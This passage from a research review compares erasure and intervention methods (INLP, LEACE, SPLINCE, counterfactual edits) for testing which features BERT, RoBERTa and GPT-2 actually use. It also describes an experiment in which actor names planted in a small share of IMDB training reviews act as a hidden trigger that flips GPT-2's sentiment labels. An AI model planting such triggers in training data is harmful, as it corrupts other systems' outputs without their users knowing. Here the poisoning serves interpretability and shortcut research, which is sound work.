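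Their example is a model that predicts people's professions without using gender. Suppose each person's vector has two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender. A probe that detected only gender would use the direction (0, 1), but the trained probe uses (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession and different genders have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the probe's direction turns these into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The first numbers now have opposite signs, so the model assigns the two people different professions. Its accuracy falls, and amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that the model had been using gender.

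The random control doesn't detect this error because a random direction in 768 dimensions will be nearly orthogonal to the profession feature, whereas the gender probe's direction is partly aligned with it. In experiments on MNLI and other data, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP destroyed more of the useful features when they were more strongly correlated with the removed property.

INLP also removes far more directions than it needs to. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the top-layer experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In their rerun of INLP, random directions did more damage than the property's own directions in two of three cases, so its results there are no evidence of use. The two newer methods remove at most one direction per label. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property,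 followed by accuracy after removing equally many random directions:

| Method | Dependencies | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

All three properties still matter with the newer methods, but much less than they seemed to with INLP. Removing dependencies causes a drop of 7 to 15 points instead of 85. The 45 tags now matter more than dependencies, the reverse of the INLP result.

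### Erasure with LEACE

Both newer methods work with the average vector of each class. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), who introduced LEACE, proved that, under the usual convex training losses, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average vector. A linear probe's average score for nouns is its score on the average noun vector, so if the average noun and verb vectors are the same, using the vector gives the probe no advantage over a constant guess.

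LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all vectors, and W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT-base, LEACE removes 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP remove 360. When applied to one layer at a time, LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. That agrees with the earlier peak for visible words, although INLP's effect peaked at layer 6 in the same comparison.

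LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose that nouns have a value of −1 or +1 along some direction, equally often, and verbs have a value of 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE does not change this direction, but a later feed-forward step could still separate nouns from verbs by the absolute value. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can remove every nonlinear trace without damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

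Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues also erased part of speech before every layer in turn, to stop later layers from recovering it, in models that predict the next word. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so how much a model seems to rely on a property still depends on the method used to erase it.

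LEACE, too, removes some information about correlated features. If gender correlates with profession, men and women also differ on average in the profession feature, and making the averages equal removes part of that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. Preserving it matters a great deal when erasing shortcuts, because they correlate with the label. For example, erasing word overlap from a BERT trained on QQP would probably also erase some of its information about which questions are duplicates.

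### Changing a property instead of removing it

Deleting part-of-speech information from a vector may leave it unlike anything the model normally processes. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) therefore changes the information about relative clauses in the vectors instead of deleting it, and measures the effect on the model's predictions of subject-verb agreement.

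*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", an intervention on the grammatical number of "boy" should not change that of "keys". Separately trained probes measured how completely each method changed the targeted property (C) and how well it preserved the other (S). Reliability is the harmonic mean of C and S, 2CS/(C + S), so a method that does nothing scores 0 even though it preserves everything.

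Canby and colleagues found that no method was reliable in all layers, but changing a property was far more reliable than removing it. Linear methods worked better in the later layers and nonlinear ones in the early and middle layers. They tested INLP and one other removal method, but not LEACE. They also used probes to score the results, so a trace of the property that these probes missed could still affect the model.

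### Actor names in film reviews

Shortcuts allow a cleaner test because researchers can plant them. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one using actors' names in IMDB film reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The researchers trained GPT-2, which reads from left to right and here answers at the last token of the prompt. They numbered its twelve layers 0 to 11.

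With the planted names in just 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy averaged over four trained models was as follows:

| Review | Original name | Matching actor | Misleading actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 87.4% | 33.4% |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

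To find the parts responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran a model on positive reviews containing the "negative" actor, then on the same reviews with a neutral name of the same length in tokens. They then repeated the first run with a single component's output copied from the second, and measured how much the difference between the two labels' scores changed. Three attention heads, one in layer 11 and two in layer 10, had the largest direct effect. These heads depended mainly on the first layer's feed-forward step at the position of the name.

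The first layer apparently retrieves information about the actor, and the late heads use it to shift the prediction towards a label. In GPT-2, a name's vector contains no information about the words after it, so the heads can use the name to favour a label without taking the rest of the review into account. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. It is premature in the order of the text, since the heads act in the last two layers.

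This pathway explains a good part of the effect, but not all. When the researchers copied its activity from runs with the misleading actor's name into runs with a neutral name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when they used the actor's name itself.

Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points. Switching off the heads that pushed most strongly towards a label reduced that drop to 6 points and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point. With the misleading actor, accuracy on positive reviews recovered to within a point of its level with the original names, but accuracy on negative reviews reached only 61.8%, compared with 73.1% with the original names. In other models, later heads have compensated for heads that researchers switched off, so a head may matter even if switching it off has little effect.

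A layer probe could have found the actor's identity in every layer of this model without showing which parts carry it to the answer. The experiment also complicates the idea of a shortcut layer, which DeRC's change to training relies on. This model seems to detect the cue near the bottom and use it near the top, so the shortcut can't be clearly assigned to a single layer.

It is less certain that BERT processes word overlap the same way. A name is a cue in one place, whereas detecting overlap requires comparing two sentences. BERT also attends in both directions, so its vector for a name can already reflect the rest of the review. Even in GPT-2, the important heads differed between training runs, and rarer shortcuts involved more components.

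### Editing the shortcut out of the text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested natural shortcuts in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base by editing the input. Their system, *UNMASK*, first has a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair. It then filters the 625 proposals with statistical tests and removes duplicates, leaving ten patterns that correlate with a label.

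A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The short program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label is unchanged. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a small threshold.

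The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The change is in percentage points and appears to refer to BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after the edit | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | both |
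| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | both |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
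| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

The conclusions were the same in all three training runs. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 percentage points. Before the edits, a simpler test had suggested that both models relied on all ten patterns, because they chose the associated label too often when the pattern was present. Unlike this test of the models' errors, the edits distinguished reliance on a pattern from correlation with it.

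The last row is harder to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a pattern that is strongly correlated with the label in the data. But the average change, −7.4 points, is larger than for two patterns that passed the significance test. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach significance.

The overlap results are strong evidence that BERT's answers depend on wording, but they probably overstate its reliance on overlap itself. Replacing shared words with paraphrases also makes an entailment harder to recognise, even for a model that ignores overlap. An edit can also change several patterns at once, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat their numbers as upper limits for each one. Classifying models only by whether they use overlap hides differences of degree. Both BERT and RoBERTa count as using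 it, but ordinary RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and ordinary BERT scored 52.4%.

Two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, served as a check on the method. Words such as "bad" and "stupid" correlate strongly with negative labels, but BERT's predictions hardly changed when edits removed them, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words presumably still expressed it. This supports the distinction between a shortcut and a word that carries the meaning, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores words like "bad" and "stupid".

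They also tried to erase the confirmed patterns from the models' vectors with LEACE. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points, which would be expected if overlap and entailment share directions in its vectors. This drop helps explain why leaving in a bias that a probe can find but the model doesn't use can be better than erasing it.

Editing the text shows that the answer depends on a cue, which no layer probe can show, but it doesn't show where in the model the cue affects the answer. To combine the two kinds of experiment, researchers could copy the [CLS] vector from the edited pair's run into the original pair's run, one layer at a time. The first layer at which this changes BERT's answer would show when information about the edit has reached [CLS] in a form the model uses.
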